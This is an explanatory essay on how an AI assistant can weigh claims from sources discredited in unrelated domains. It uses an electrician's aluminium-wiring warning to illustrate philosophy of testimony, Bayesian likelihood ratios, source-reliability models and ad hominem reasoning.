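# How AI assistants should weigh claims from sources discredited in unrelated domains

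## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Most of what it tells people is based on what other people have written, and some of those writers have been badly wrong or dishonest about something else. Companies that train assistants face the practical problem of how much that failure should count against a writer's claims on a different subject. This is a version of an older question, when a hearer may take someone's word, which philosophers have argued about since at least the eighteenth century.

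Suppose a licensed electrician has a website. On one page he argues that the moon landings never happened. On another he warns that old aluminium wiring raises the risk of a house fire. A user whose house was built in the 1960s reads both pages and asks an assistant whether to believe the warning.

The warning is true. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency responsible for the safety of household products, investigated fires in aluminium-wired homes and commissioned a national survey. According to CPSC's *Repairing Aluminum Wiring* (2011), aluminium-wired homes built before 1972 are 55 times more likely than copper-wired ones to have at least one outlet connection that reaches "Fire Hazard Conditions". The surveyors applied that label if the cover plate's screws reached 149°C, the outlet gave off sparks, or material around it had charred. An electrician who wrote that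 these homes have 55 times as many fires would be overstating the finding. The danger is at the connections, where the metal deteriorates, resistance rises and the joint overheats. Builders began using aluminium for ordinary household circuits when copper ran short in the mid-1960s. CPSC estimated in *May Is National Electrical Safety Month* (2003) that about 2 million American homes were built with it between 1965 and 1973.

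Some electricians recommend repairing aluminium wiring by joining short lengths of copper to it with twist-on connectors, which cost much less than the repairs CPSC approves. In laboratory tests that CPSC sponsored, substantial numbers of those connectors overheated severely. An electrician with sound views about the moon could therefore be right about the hazard and still give dangerous advice on how to fix it.

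### Terms

Testimony is any statement that a person, outlet, document or program offers as true and that the hearer has not checked. Philosophers use the word more broadly than everyday English, which associates it with courtrooms and eyewitnesses. *Against Gullibility* (Elizabeth Fricker, 1994) applies it to serious assertions on any subject. The source is whoever or whatever the hearer takes the claim to come from. That may be the electrician or the website, which can have different histories if several people write for the site.

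A source can mislead a hearer through lack of competence or lack of honesty. Competence is how often a source gets things right when it tries to, and honesty is how far it says what it believes. Fricker draws the same distinction. She defines a speaker as trustworthy about a particular utterance if the utterance is sincere and the speaker is competent on that point, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. Because the definition covers one utterance at a time, a speaker who is unreliable in general can meet it on a given occasion, and a hearer can know that she does. In the example, much depends on why the electrician wrote the moon page. If he believes it, he has misjudged a body of historical evidence. If he wrote it to draw visitors to his site, he has lied for gain, and he might have a similar reason to exaggerate a hazard that he is paid to repair.

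A domain, or subject, is a set of questions that require the same knowledge and methods and involve the same motives. Whether an electrical connection will overheat and whether a given connector is safe fairly clearly belong to the same domain. Whether a homeowner should pay a particular electrician to rewire the house requires the same knowledge but involves a financial motive that the other two questions lack.

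A source's track record is the list of its past claims that someone has checked, with the results. A discredited source is one that has proved seriously wrong or dishonest on at least one subject. This definition is broad, and the electrician meets it even if everything he has published about wiring is correct. It leaves open the carry-over, which is the degree to which a source's failure on one subject predicts failure on another.

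An assistant also needs to keep evidence about the speaker separate from evidence about the claim, as Fricker insists. A hearer may have her own grounds for or against a statement, as well as grounds for trusting the speaker, and she can weigh the two against each other only if she has estimated them separately. Fricker therefore would not mark a speaker down merely because the claim sounds incredible, since that would count the same doubt twice. Similarly, once an assistant has read the CPSC booklet, its grounds for accepting the warning no longer depend on the electrician, and the check mainly adds a correct entry to his track record. The assistant is still relying on testimony, because it has not measured any outlets itself and is trusting an agency that paid people to inspect them.

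### Two views of when to trust

Most philosophers on both sides of the debate accept that testimony is an important source of knowledge, as Gelfert (2018) observes in *Testimony*. They disagree about how and when people learn from it.

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* formulates the view, those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and the hearer must also have no undefeated "defeater", meaning unanswered evidence that the statement is false or unlikely to be true. The view goes back to *Of Miracles*, where David Hume traced all trust in witnesses to experience of how often reports match the facts.

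Two of Hume's remarks suggest different ways to treat the electrician. Hume thought that the strength of testimony varies with how constantly a "particular kind of report" has agreed with the facts, which favours judging the electrician's reliability on wiring separately from reliability on the history of space flight. But he also wrote that a man "noted for falsehood and villany" has "no manner of authority with us", which sounds like a judgment of the whole person. The remarks are compatible if a man becomes noted for falsehood only by lying often and about many things, and one page about the moon, perhaps sincerely meant, falls well short of that.

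Fricker defends a narrower version called local reductionism, which requires a hearer to show only that this speaker can be trusted about this statement, not that testimony in general is reliable. Her Oxford page describes this requirement as modest, since the hearer needs only some empirical evidence, possibly broad and non-specific, that the informant is trustworthy "about her topic". In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker allows that someone "notoriously inaccurate about many things" may still be right about what she had for breakfast or whether she has a headache. A hearer may presume competence on such everyday matters while staying alert for signs of trouble, but on harder subjects the hearer needs to know something specific about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

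Aluminium wiring is one of the harder subjects, so on this view the electrician deserves a hearing because he is licensed. If a stranger of unknown trade gave the same warning and also denied the moon landings, Fricker's hearer would have no grounds for believing the warning on the stranger's word. The denial would hardly matter, because the hearer had no reason to trust him in the first place. Fricker adds that working out why a speaker said something is a better way to judge him than counting his past successes and failures. When an electrician warns about aluminium connections, the most likely explanation is that he has seen scorched ones or learned about them in his trade, and his opinion of the moon landings does little to weaken that explanation.

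Non-reductionists, the opposing camp, treat trust as the default. A hearer may believe what she is told without first gathering evidence about the speaker, unless she has an undefeated defeater, meaning a reason for doubt that has not itself been answered. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave a classic statement of this idea in 1764, which Diller (2010) quotes in *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*. Reid believed that nature gives people a propensity to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe one another. He thought the propensity to tell the truth was so strong that even the worst liars tell a hundred truths for every lie, and that nobody lies without some temptation. In his view, the disposition to believe has no limit in young children, weakens as they meet with deceit, and stays fairly strong through life. Diller credits C. A. J. Coady, more than anyone else, with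 bringing testimony back into philosophy. In a 1992 book, Coady grouped testimony with perception, memory and inference, and pointed out that "Jones told me" can be as proper an answer to "How do you know?" as "I saw it".

For Reid or Coady, a hearer is entitled to believe the electrician's warning by default, and the issue is whether the moon page defeats that entitlement. Fricker, who opposes this view, distinguishes two kinds of condition that bear on trust. Some are strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy on the point at issue. Others only cancel the hearer's right to assume that he is trustworthy, so the hearer has to look into the matter before believing him. A record of lying to customers about their wiring would be the stronger kind. The moon page is at most the weaker kind, and a hearer who thought it had no bearing on wiring would go on trusting him as before.

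The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the standard objection to reductionism with a traveller who asks a stranger in a foreign country for directions to her hotel. She seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Critics also object to global reductionism, which requires evidence that testimony as a whole is reliable. They argue that nobody has time to confirm enough testimony at first hand, and that testimony is too varied to judge as a whole, since friends who are reliable about their taste in music may be unreliable about politics. The standard objection to non-reductionism is that it permits gullibility, and the usual example is an anonymous blogger whom a reader has no particular reason to doubt.

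The complaint about gullibility seems more serious for an assistant, since much of what it reads is anonymous web pages and little of it resembles a passer-by's answer to a traveller. Lack of time is also less of a problem for an assistant, because it can run a search for each claim. On both views, the electrician's moon page matters only as far as it is evidence about what he says on wiring. But when little is known about him, a reductionist wants some reason to trust him on wiring, while a non-reductionist trusts him unless there is some reason not to.

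### How an assistant's position differs from a person's

Claims reach an assistant through its training text, the pages it retrieves and the text users paste in. In training, a developer adjusts the model until it predicts a very large body of writing. A sentence from the electrician's site has a small effect on the model, as do similar sentences from manuals and forums, and afterwards the model may be unable to recover who wrote which. A retrieved page usually comes with an address and sometimes an author's name, so the assistant can take the source into account. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on retrieved texts that contradicted one another. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from a less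 credible source could reverse the preference. Pasted text comes with the least evidence of its origin. The assistant has only the user's word for where it came from, and a user who copies out the paragraph on wiring may not mention what the site says about the moon.

An assistant with a search tool can often check a claim quickly. Once it has opened the CPSC booklet, the electrician's character hardly matters. A person could do the same, though not for every claim in a day's reading. But the published evidence has gaps. CPSC has no survey data on aluminium-wired homes built after 1972, yet cable installed up to the mid-1970s may contain aluminium. If the user's house dates from 1974, the best evidence available may be the word of an electrician who has opened many walls from that year. The assistant then has to decide how much weight to give his word, taking his moon page into account.

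An assistant also answers a great many people with the same habits of judgement, so its mistakes do not cancel out as those of separate individuals can. A homeowner who misjudges an electrician misleads himself and perhaps a neighbour, and other homeowners will err in other directions. If an assistant dismisses the warning for one owner of an aluminium-wired house, it will probably dismiss it for thousands.

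The assistant's knowledge of reputations may also be out of date. A model's training data ends at some date, and since then the electrician may have taken down the moon page, lost his licence or sold the site. A search can correct this only if the assistant runs one. Official information can become outdated too. In 2011 CPSC described one of its approved connectors as too new to have a long safety record, which may no longer be true simply because time has passed.

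Written text also lacks the cues that people use face to face. Fricker thinks that tone and manner very often reveal insincerity, while honest error is much harder to spot and requires some knowledge of the speaker's strengths and failings. An assistant working from text never has those cues, so it depends more on what it can find out about the source's record, training and motives.

### Two opposite errors

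An assistant can make the mistake of ignoring a past failure that bears on the claim. Suppose the electrician had once recommended twist-on connectors as a permanent repair, and several of them had overheated. If the assistant passed on his next repair tip without comment because he holds a licence, it would overlook the most useful thing it knew about him.

An assistant can also reject a claim because of a failure that has little or no bearing on it. If it tells the user to disregard the warning because its author denies the moon landings, a connection may be left heating up behind a cover plate. The user may get no other warning, since according to CPSC, failing aluminium connections seldom give easily detected signs. Even when the assistant is unsure what to believe, its advice should take into account that ignoring a true warning could destroy the house, while acting on a false one would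 mean paying for an inspection.

A flat rule will not avoid both errors. An assistant will reject the wiring warning if it rejects everything from discredited sources, and it will repeat the bad repair tip if it never considers a source's past. Rejecting a claim because of facts about the person who made it is an ad hominem argument, and whether that is a mistake depends on whether the facts are evidence about the claim. How strong such evidence can be when the hearer knows only of one failure on another subject is a question about probability.

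## How much one failure should lower trust on another subject

Probability theory can answer this exactly, provided the hearer supplies a few numbers. She starts from the prior, which is how probable the claim is before she counts the source's word. She also needs the likelihood ratio of the statement: how much more probable it is that the source would make it if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

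*odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio*

Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 20% chance that aluminium wiring is a fire hazard, so her odds are 1 to 4. An electrician then tells her that it is. If electricians like him would say so 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, his claim should multiply her odds by 80/20, or 4. Her odds become 4 to 4, so she should now think there is a 50% chance that the wiring is a hazard.

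The likelihood ratio accounts for whatever she knows about the electrician's reliability. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) shows this with a model in which a source is either reliable or unreliable. To find the chance that he would give the warning if the hazard is real, she averages the chance for a reliable source and the chance for an unreliable one, weighting each by how likely he is to be that kind of source. She works out the chance that he would give it if there is no hazard in the same way. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a single likelihood ratio, which she can use as before.

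There is therefore a limit to how much a doubtful source can change belief. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the electrician accurately reports what he has seen, and a 40% chance that his report is no better than a coin toss. Even if he describes a laboratory test that would settle the matter, the likelihood ratio is at most (0.6 + 0.2) / 0.2, which is 4. His report can raise a listener's belief from 50% to at most 80%. Hahn and colleagues found that people's judgements broadly follow this pattern. They asked 97 sixth-form students how convinced a listener should be by various arguments, for example that a drug was safe because one experiment, or fifty, had found no side effects. Citing fifty experiments instead of one strengthened the argument more when the report came from the journal *Science* than when it came from a circular email.

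### Worthless sources and misleading ones

If a source would make the same statement whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A homeowner who decides that the electrician's warning is uninformative should therefore return to her prior of 20%, not drop to zero. His warning would be evidence against a hazard only if he were more likely to give it when there was no hazard than when there was one. With a ratio of 1/4, for instance, her 20% would fall to about 6%.

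If a source errs equally often in both directions on yes-or-no questions, its answers are uninformative when it is right half the time, and they are evidence for the opposite only when it is wrong more often than right. When there are more possible answers, a source can be right less than half the time and still be informative. For example, if a fire has ten equally likely causes and an investigator picks the right one 30% of the time, he is usually wrong, but his answer still raises the probability of the cause he names from 10% to 30%.

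Few sources are reliably wrong, because that takes nearly as much knowledge as being right. In *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that faulty reasoning does not produce "antitrue" conclusions that a reader can negate to find the truth. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, a blog post responding to him, quotes his example of flying saucers, in which the existence of embarrassing believers is evidence against alien visitors only if there would be fewer such believers were the aliens real. Similarly, a moon-landing denier's warning that some wiring is dangerous is evidence that it is safe only if such people warn less often about dangerous wiring than about safe wiring.

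A dishonest source is a better candidate, but dishonesty often makes a statement uninformative without reversing it. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe a hearer who is unsure whether a message comes from the process its sender claims. In one of their examples, the sender may be asserting a claim to raise belief in it, whether or not it is true. Suppose the homeowner is 60% sure that the electrician is an honest inspector who is right 90% of the time, and 40% sure that he is a salesman who warns everybody. The likelihood ratio of his warning is then 0.94 / 0.46, or about 2, compared with 9 for an inspector she fully trusted. Her belief in the hazard rises from 20% to 34%, while her confidence that he is an honest inspector falls from 60% to 28%, because a salesman was more likely to give the warning.

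If he had told her the wiring was safe, his word would have counted at the full ratio of 9, because the salesman never says that. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. Computer scientists who combine conflicting databases have had the same problem, which *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (2012) handles by modelling "two-sided source quality".

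People seem to treat a poor source's claim as evidence against the claim more readily than the theory justifies. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues asked participants to rate how convincing a claim was, then rate it again after learning who had made it. One claim, that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Unreliable speakers lowered belief by an average of 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in one experiment and 1.7 in another. The researchers interpret this as a sign that participants thought the speakers were wrong more often than right. But participants first read the claim without a source, and may have given it some credit as coming from an ordinary person. Part of the drop could then be belief returning to its level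 before they read the claim.

### One error, worked through

To see what an error on one subject implies for another, suppose that 700 of 1,000 sources are careful and right 90% of the time, and the other 300 are careless and right 60% of the time. Every question is yes-or-no, and errors are equally likely in both directions. A source picked at random has an 81% chance of being right (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60%).

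Now each source makes one claim on subject A. The careful ones make 70 errors and the careless ones 120. So a source that made an error has a 63% chance (120/190) of being careless, up from 30%. If carelessness is a fixed trait that affects every subject equally, these 190 sources will be right on subject B 71% of the time, ten percentage points below the rate for all the sources.

Carelessness may not be so general. Suppose a source's type on A carries over to B in only 30% of cases, and in the other 70% its type on B is drawn at random from the original mix. Expected accuracy on B is then 0.3 × 71% + 0.7 × 81% = 78%, three points lower than before the error.

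A good record on B can outweigh either penalty. In the harsher case, where the trait carries over completely, if someone has checked ten of the source's claims on B and found them all correct, its expected accuracy on B rises to 89%, compared with 90% if it had made no error on A. A careful source is 1.5 times as likely as a careless one to get any one claim right (90% against 60%), so ten correct claims multiply the odds that the source is careful by about 58, from 70:120 after the error to about 34:1.

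| What the hearer knows | Chance the source is careful on B | Expected accuracy on B | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a claim with a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 81% | 4.3 | 52% |
| One error on A, complete carry-over | 37% | 71% | 2.5 | 38% |
| One error on A, 30% carry-over | 60% | 78% | 3.5 | 47% |
| One error on A, complete carry-over, ten out of ten on B | 97% | 89% | 8.2 | 67% |

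Four correct answers are enough to make up for the error. The error divides the odds that the source is careful by four, and the four correct answers together multiply those odds by five.

The kind of error matters too. If a question is so hard that careful sources get it wrong 35% of the time and careless ones 45%, an error raises the chance that a source is careless only from 30% to 36%. But suppose 1% of careful electricians and 10% of careless ones deny the moon landings. A denial then makes it 81% likely that this electrician is careless, and his expected accuracy on wiring falls to 66% with complete carry-over, or 76% with a carry-over of 30%. In this model, no number of errors on other subjects can push that accuracy below 60%, because even careless sources are right that often, so his warning would always be at least weak evidence for the hazard.

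### Two theories of what an unreliable source is

Philosophers have built more general models of the same kind. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare the two best known. In the model that Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann set out in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one is a randomizer, whose statements have no connection with the truth. If *r* is the probability that the source is reliable and *a* is the probability that a randomizer would assert the claim, the likelihood ratio is

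*(r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)*

This is never less than 1, so the model has no room for a source whose word supports the opposite.

Bovens and Hartmann's model also assumes that a reliable source makes no mistakes, so one proven falsehood shows that the source is a randomizer. If the same reliability applied to every subject, a homeowner who read the moon page would have to treat everything the electrician wrote about wiring as noise. Merdes and colleagues describe a similar effect when a source contradicts itself on a single question. Its reliability drops to zero, and belief in the claim returns to the prior. They defend the model as a minimal picture that a hearer might form of a stranger, and point out that Bovens and Hartmann never meant it as an account of how people come to say things. The model would be a poor rule for handling known errors, since nobody believes that competent electricians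 are infallible about everything.

The other model, by Erik Olsson, allows a source's accuracy to be anywhere from always right to always wrong. The hearer assigns probabilities to these levels of accuracy and updates them as reports come in. The example above of careful and careless sources is a simplified version of this model with only two levels of accuracy.

In both models, a hearer can also revise her trust in a source when she cannot check its claim. If the source says something she finds improbable, she lowers her estimate of its reliability, and she also raises her belief in the claim a little if she had some trust in the source. This risks the double counting that Fricker warned against. The models avoid it if the hearer considers all of a source's reports together. Merdes and colleagues show that double counting returns if she considers the reports one at a time and treats each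 revised estimate as a fresh starting point. Her final belief then depends on the order in which the reports arrived.

People do revise their trust in this way. In a further experiment by Collins and colleagues, 416 participants judged a neutral claim, most of them after reading another claim by the same speaker. Those who had read an earlier claim rated the neutral one 0.64 points lower, out of 10, when the earlier claim had been unexpected than when it had been expected. The two claims were usually on neighbouring subjects, such as a cough remedy and a heart medicine, or a horse race and a yacht race, so the result is weak evidence about subjects as far apart as space flight and wiring.

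Updating trust after each report is a poor way to find out whom to trust. Merdes and colleagues simulated hearers who did this over ten reports from one source, starting from an expected reliability of two-thirds. On average, they ended up hardly more accurate than a hearer who kept the same level of trust throughout. When the source was mostly wrong, they usually failed to notice, because its consistent falsehoods looked like consistent truths. The researchers conclude that neither model solves this problem unless the hearer has a relevant record of the source's past success.

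The ten correct answers in the worked example must therefore have been checked against the facts. An assistant that marked the electrician correct whenever he agreed with its existing beliefs would mostly be measuring its own opinions.

### Where the assumptions fail

The careful/careless model assumes that one hidden trait explains all of a source's errors. Real sources err for several reasons, such as ignorance, haste and the wish to sell something, and each may affect only some subjects. Researchers who design software to reconcile conflicting data have found it useful to drop the assumption. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) reports that when questions fall into sets, it is better to estimate a source's reliability separately for each set, and describes one system that treats a single website as several sources. However, each estimate then rests on fewer checked claims, and an assistant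 may have none about wiring from a given electrician. A partial carry-over lets the assistant use evidence from other subjects when it has no record on the current one, and give that evidence less weight as the record grows.

Another assumption is that errors are independent, so that each checked claim adds new information. If the electrician copied his ten correct answers from one manual, they count as closer to one correct answer than to ten, and his expected accuracy after an error on A is 74% instead of 89%. Similarly, a dozen false statements about moon photographs on one page may all follow from a single mistake of judgement.

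Independence matters just as much when several sources agree. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, an earlier paper by Bovens and Hartmann, assumes that no source's report is affected by what the others say. Their chapter on testimony points out that, under this assumption, witnesses who agree on an odd story can inspire more confidence than witnesses who agree on a plausible one. Suppose each witness is equally likely to be reliable or to pick at random among the possible answers, each with equal probability. If there are only two possible answers, one witness makes his answer 75% likely, and two who agree make it 90% likely. If there are ten, one witness makes his answer only 55% likely, but two who agree make it 93% likely, since they would rarely pick the same answer by luck. Twenty websites that deny the moon landings provide no such support if they took the idea from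 one another.

Another assumption of the model is that the hearer found the error by checking one claim at random. In practice she often hears of a failure because it became notorious or because somebody went looking for one. Suppose a source has made 20 claims on subject A, and she learns only that at least one was wrong. Nearly every careless source will have been wrong at least once in 20 claims, but so will 88% of careful ones. The chance that this source is careless therefore rises only from 30% to 33%, and even with complete carry-over its expected accuracy on B falls only from 81% to 80%. A prolific writer whose critics have checked everything he has published will look worse than an obscure one whom nobody has checked. To correct for this, an assistant needs to know roughly how many claims were checked, as well as how many failed.

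People often hear about claims, like failures, because they are striking. Suppose 20 electricians independently judge whether a type of wiring is dangerous, each with the 81% accuracy of the original mix. Even if the wiring is safe, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will call it dangerous. A user who searches for warnings will almost certainly find one whether or not the wiring is dangerous, so finding one has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The proportion of electricians who agree is then much more informative than the character of the one whose page came up first.

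### What remains to be measured

Some of these assumptions can go without losing the main result. Let every source have its own accuracy on A and its own accuracy on B, distributed in any way at all. If the hearer learns that a randomly chosen claim on A was wrong, then

*fall in expected accuracy on B = covariance of the two accuracies / average error rate on A*

The covariance measures how far sources that do better than average on A also do better than average on B. If the two are unrelated, it is zero, and the error should not lower trust on the other subject. In the example with complete carry-over, the covariance is 0.0189, and dividing it by the average error rate of 0.19 gives the ten-point fall. With 30% carry-over, the covariance and the fall are both 30% as large.

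How far trust should fall depends partly on how much sources differ in accuracy. If all electricians were about equally accurate, one error would be bad luck, and we would learn almost nothing from it about the electrician who made it. The fall also depends on how much accuracy on one subject carries over to another, which Bayes' rule cannot provide. People who treat subjects as wholly separate assume the carry-over is zero, and those who write a source off altogether assume it is close to the maximum.

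In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants use a simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a fixed accuracy on each task. Participants who rated the system ten points higher at the end of one task expected it to be three to four points more accurate at the start of the next. The researchers assume that it is rational to start afresh with each task, so they describe this as a failure to reset. It would be a mistake if skill at grammar were unrelated to skill at planning trips. But if AI systems that are good at one tend to be good at the other, some adjustment is correct, and three or four points in ten might be about right. For human sources, the right adjustment depends on how far dishonesty and poor judgement each carry over between subjects. These need to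 be measured separately because they may carry over to different degrees.

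## When facts about the speaker are evidence and when they are a fallacy

Logic textbooks usually list ad hominem arguments (arguments against the person) as fallacies. Yet a hearer who applies Bayes' rule may trust the electrician's warning a little less because of his moon page, which is also ad hominem reasoning. Cook (2011) accepts both points in *Bad logic, but good statistics*: a statement from an unreliable source isn't necessarily false, but it is more likely to be.

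An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Most everyday arguments are not valid, and some valid ones are useless. Hahn, Harris and Oaksford (2012), in *Rational argument, rational inference*, give the example "God exists, because God exists", which is valid but cannot raise anyone's belief in God. They instead judge an argument by how much it should change a hearer's beliefs. By that standard, some personal attacks are good arguments and others are worthless.

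### Kinds of attack on the speaker

Philosophers usually distinguish three forms of ad hominem argument. The abusive form attacks the speaker directly. The philosopher Douglas Walton described it as an inference from "A is of bad character" to "A's argument should not be accepted". "Bad character" is very broad. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, illustrate the abusive form with the remark that someone who recommends a Ford knows nothing about cars. That remark may be polite, true and very useful to a buyer.

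In the circumstantial form, the critic points to something in the speaker's situation. Walton's version concerns actions that suggest the speaker isn't committed to what he recommends. One example is a man who calls a company the best for a job after marrying the chief executive's daughter. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* (Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2014) quotes a simpler definition, in which the critic casts suspicion on the speaker's motives. An electrician who warns about wiring he is paid to replace is open to this attack, whatever he thinks about the moon.

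The "you too" form, or *tu quoque*, accuses the speaker of failing to follow his own advice. A patient might dismiss a doctor's advice to stop smoking because the doctor smokes. The doctor's habit is very weak evidence about whether smoking is harmful, since addiction explains it at least as well as disbelief does. But if an electrician warned customers against aluminium wiring and had just used it in his own house, his choice would be some evidence that he didn't believe the warning.

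The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. It covers more than attacks on people, because a claim can also come from a website, a tradition or a program. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was no reason to believe in the ring, but chemists who later tested the structure had no reason to count the daydream against it. A claim's origin does matter when the hearer has no other evidence.

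Walton thought people could properly use ad hominem arguments to attack a speaker's credibility and so criticise an argument that depends on it. Some philosophers explain these legitimate cases with a theory of good and bad character in arguers. Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, considers such a theory unnecessary, because anyone who judges arguments by their evidence must already accept that facts about a speaker can be evidence.

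### What the argument needs

"He was wrong about the moon, so his claim about wiring is doubtful" leaves most of its premises unstated. For a speaker S and two subjects A and B, the full argument is:

1. S said something seriously wrong about A.
2. The error came from a weakness in S's competence or honesty.
3. The same weakness affects what S says about B.
4. The hearer's belief about B rests on S's word.
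5. So the hearer should trust the claim about B less than she would if S had not made the error.

To know that S was wrong about A, the hearer needs evidence about A from another source, and she needs to know that the claim is really S's. Several people may write for the electrician's website, or the moon page may be a parody. The moon landings are about as well documented as any event of the 1960s, so there is no doubt that the page's claim is false. On a disputed subject, an apparent error may only be a disagreement.

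Before she blames an error on a weakness in the speaker, she also has to rule out bad luck. A careful forecaster will sometimes give a 10% chance to something that then happens, and a careful scientist can rely on data that another laboratory falsified. Bad luck can't easily explain why someone denies the moon landings.

When people dismiss a claim because its source was wrong about something else, they assume that the source's fault carries over to the new subject. They seldom state this premise, though it is the one most likely to be false. If an electrician was wrong about space flight because he knows nothing about it, that ignorance doesn't extend to outlets. But a habit of lying for money might affect what he says about outlets, especially when he is selling a repair.

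The premise about relying on S's word fails whenever the homeowner has good evidence of her own. Even if all the premises are true, they support only trusting S less, and don't show that the claim is false or that S should keep quiet. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* gives an example from an American tariff debate. Democrats said that a protective tariff would raise the cost of living, and an opponent answered by bringing up one of their past failings. The textbook classes the answer as a fallacy because it doesn't show that they were wrong about the tariff. Voters who had only the party's forecast could reasonably have asked about its past forecasts.

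### Taking someone's word and checking an argument

If the electrician only asserts that aluminium wiring is dangerous, a homeowner who believes him is relying on his testimony alone, so his character matters. If he also explains why the connections overheat and cites the CPSC survey, she can check whether the survey exists and whether the conclusion follows.

Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the difference in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). If a famous geologist and a teenager with a criminal record each make a surprising assertion about rocks and give no reasons, it makes sense to believe the geologist far more readily. But an expert's opinion is evidence mainly because experts tend to have good reasons for their opinions. Once a hearer has examined the reasons, the reputation behind them adds little. In probability terms, the evidence screens off the speaker if

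*P(claim | evidence, speaker) = P(claim | evidence)*

that is, if learning who presented the evidence makes no further difference to someone who already has it.

In the worked example from probability theory, a homeowner with a prior of 20% reached 52% if she knew nothing about the electrician, and 47% if she knew of one error on another subject with a carry-over of 30%. Suppose she now reads a safety survey whose findings are 100 times as likely if the hazard is real as if it isn't. If the electrician's warning came entirely from that survey, she should be 96% confident whichever electrician told her about it. If he was also reporting what he had seen in other houses, his warning is still additional evidence, but the error now lowers her confidence by only about 0.2 percentage points.

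Background knowledge has a similar effect. Oaksford and Hahn compare an attack on a doctor who advises against smoking with an attack on someone who recommends an investment. In their model, the hearer at first assumes that the speaker is almost certainly reliable, and the attack lowers that probability to 50%. For the investment, on which the hearer started with an open mind, confidence drops from 99.5% to 75%. For smoking, which the hearer already thought 80% likely to be harmful, it drops from 99.9% to 92%. "But she smokes herself" seems a weak reply partly because people already know that smoking is harmful.

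Screening off is rarely complete, because most arguments contain some testimony. The homeowner can follow an explanation of why a loose joint heats up, but she probably can't tell whether the temperatures in it are realistic. If the electrician says he has replaced 200 scorched outlets, she has only his word for that number, however sound the rest of his argument is. Yudkowsky also concedes that hearers can never ignore authority entirely, because a better authority is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side. A less competent speaker may give an argument in which every step is correct but leave out a decisive objection because he has never heard of it.

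### When the speaker chooses the evidence

A dishonest speaker may know of an objection and leave it out. Checking the steps of the argument then isn't enough, because all the evidence can be genuine while the selection is misleading.

Suppose an electrician shows a homeowner photographs of three scorched outlets from her house. Each outlet has a 30% chance of being scorched if the wiring is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is sound. If he opened three outlets at random and found all three scorched, the likelihood ratio is (0.3/0.1)³, or 27, and her belief that the wiring is dangerous should rise from 20% to 87%. But he may have opened all 20 outlets and photographed three scorched ones. He could do that in 96% of houses with dangerous wiring and 32% of houses with sound wiring, so the ratio is only 3 and her belief should rise to 43%.

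If she doesn't know which he did, even a slight suspicion matters:

| Chance that he searched for scorched outlets | Likelihood ratio of the photographs | Belief in the hazard, from a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 87% |
| 1% | 8.6 | 68% |
| 10% | 3.6 | 48% |
| 100% | 3.0 | 43% |

The ratio falls so fast because an honest inspector would rarely find three scorched outlets out of three, even in a dangerous house (2.7% of the time), while a man who goes looking for three will nearly always find them. If learning that he had lied about something else raised her suspicion from 1% to 10%, her belief should fall by 20 percentage points, even though the photographs are the same. An error of competence would matter less here, because she could see for herself if a careless electrician had misread a mark as scorching.

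What a speaker leaves out can turn favourable evidence into unfavourable evidence. If the homeowner knows that he opened all 20 outlets and would have shown her every scorched one, three scorched outlets suggest that the house is sound, because she should expect about two in a sound house and six in a dangerous one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.38, and her belief should fall to 9%. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) studied the same effect in faint praise. A reference that mentions only that James is punctual and polite lowers a reader's opinion of him, because a referee who had something better to report would have reported it. Their model includes the reader's belief that whatever the speaker didn't mention isn't there.

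The remedy is to find out how the speaker chose the evidence. The homeowner can ask how many outlets he opened, or she can pick three herself and watch him open them, which makes his honesty matter much less. An assistant that only confirms the citations on the electrician's page hasn't checked how he chose them. To do that, it has to search for evidence he didn't cite, including evidence that aluminium wiring is safe.

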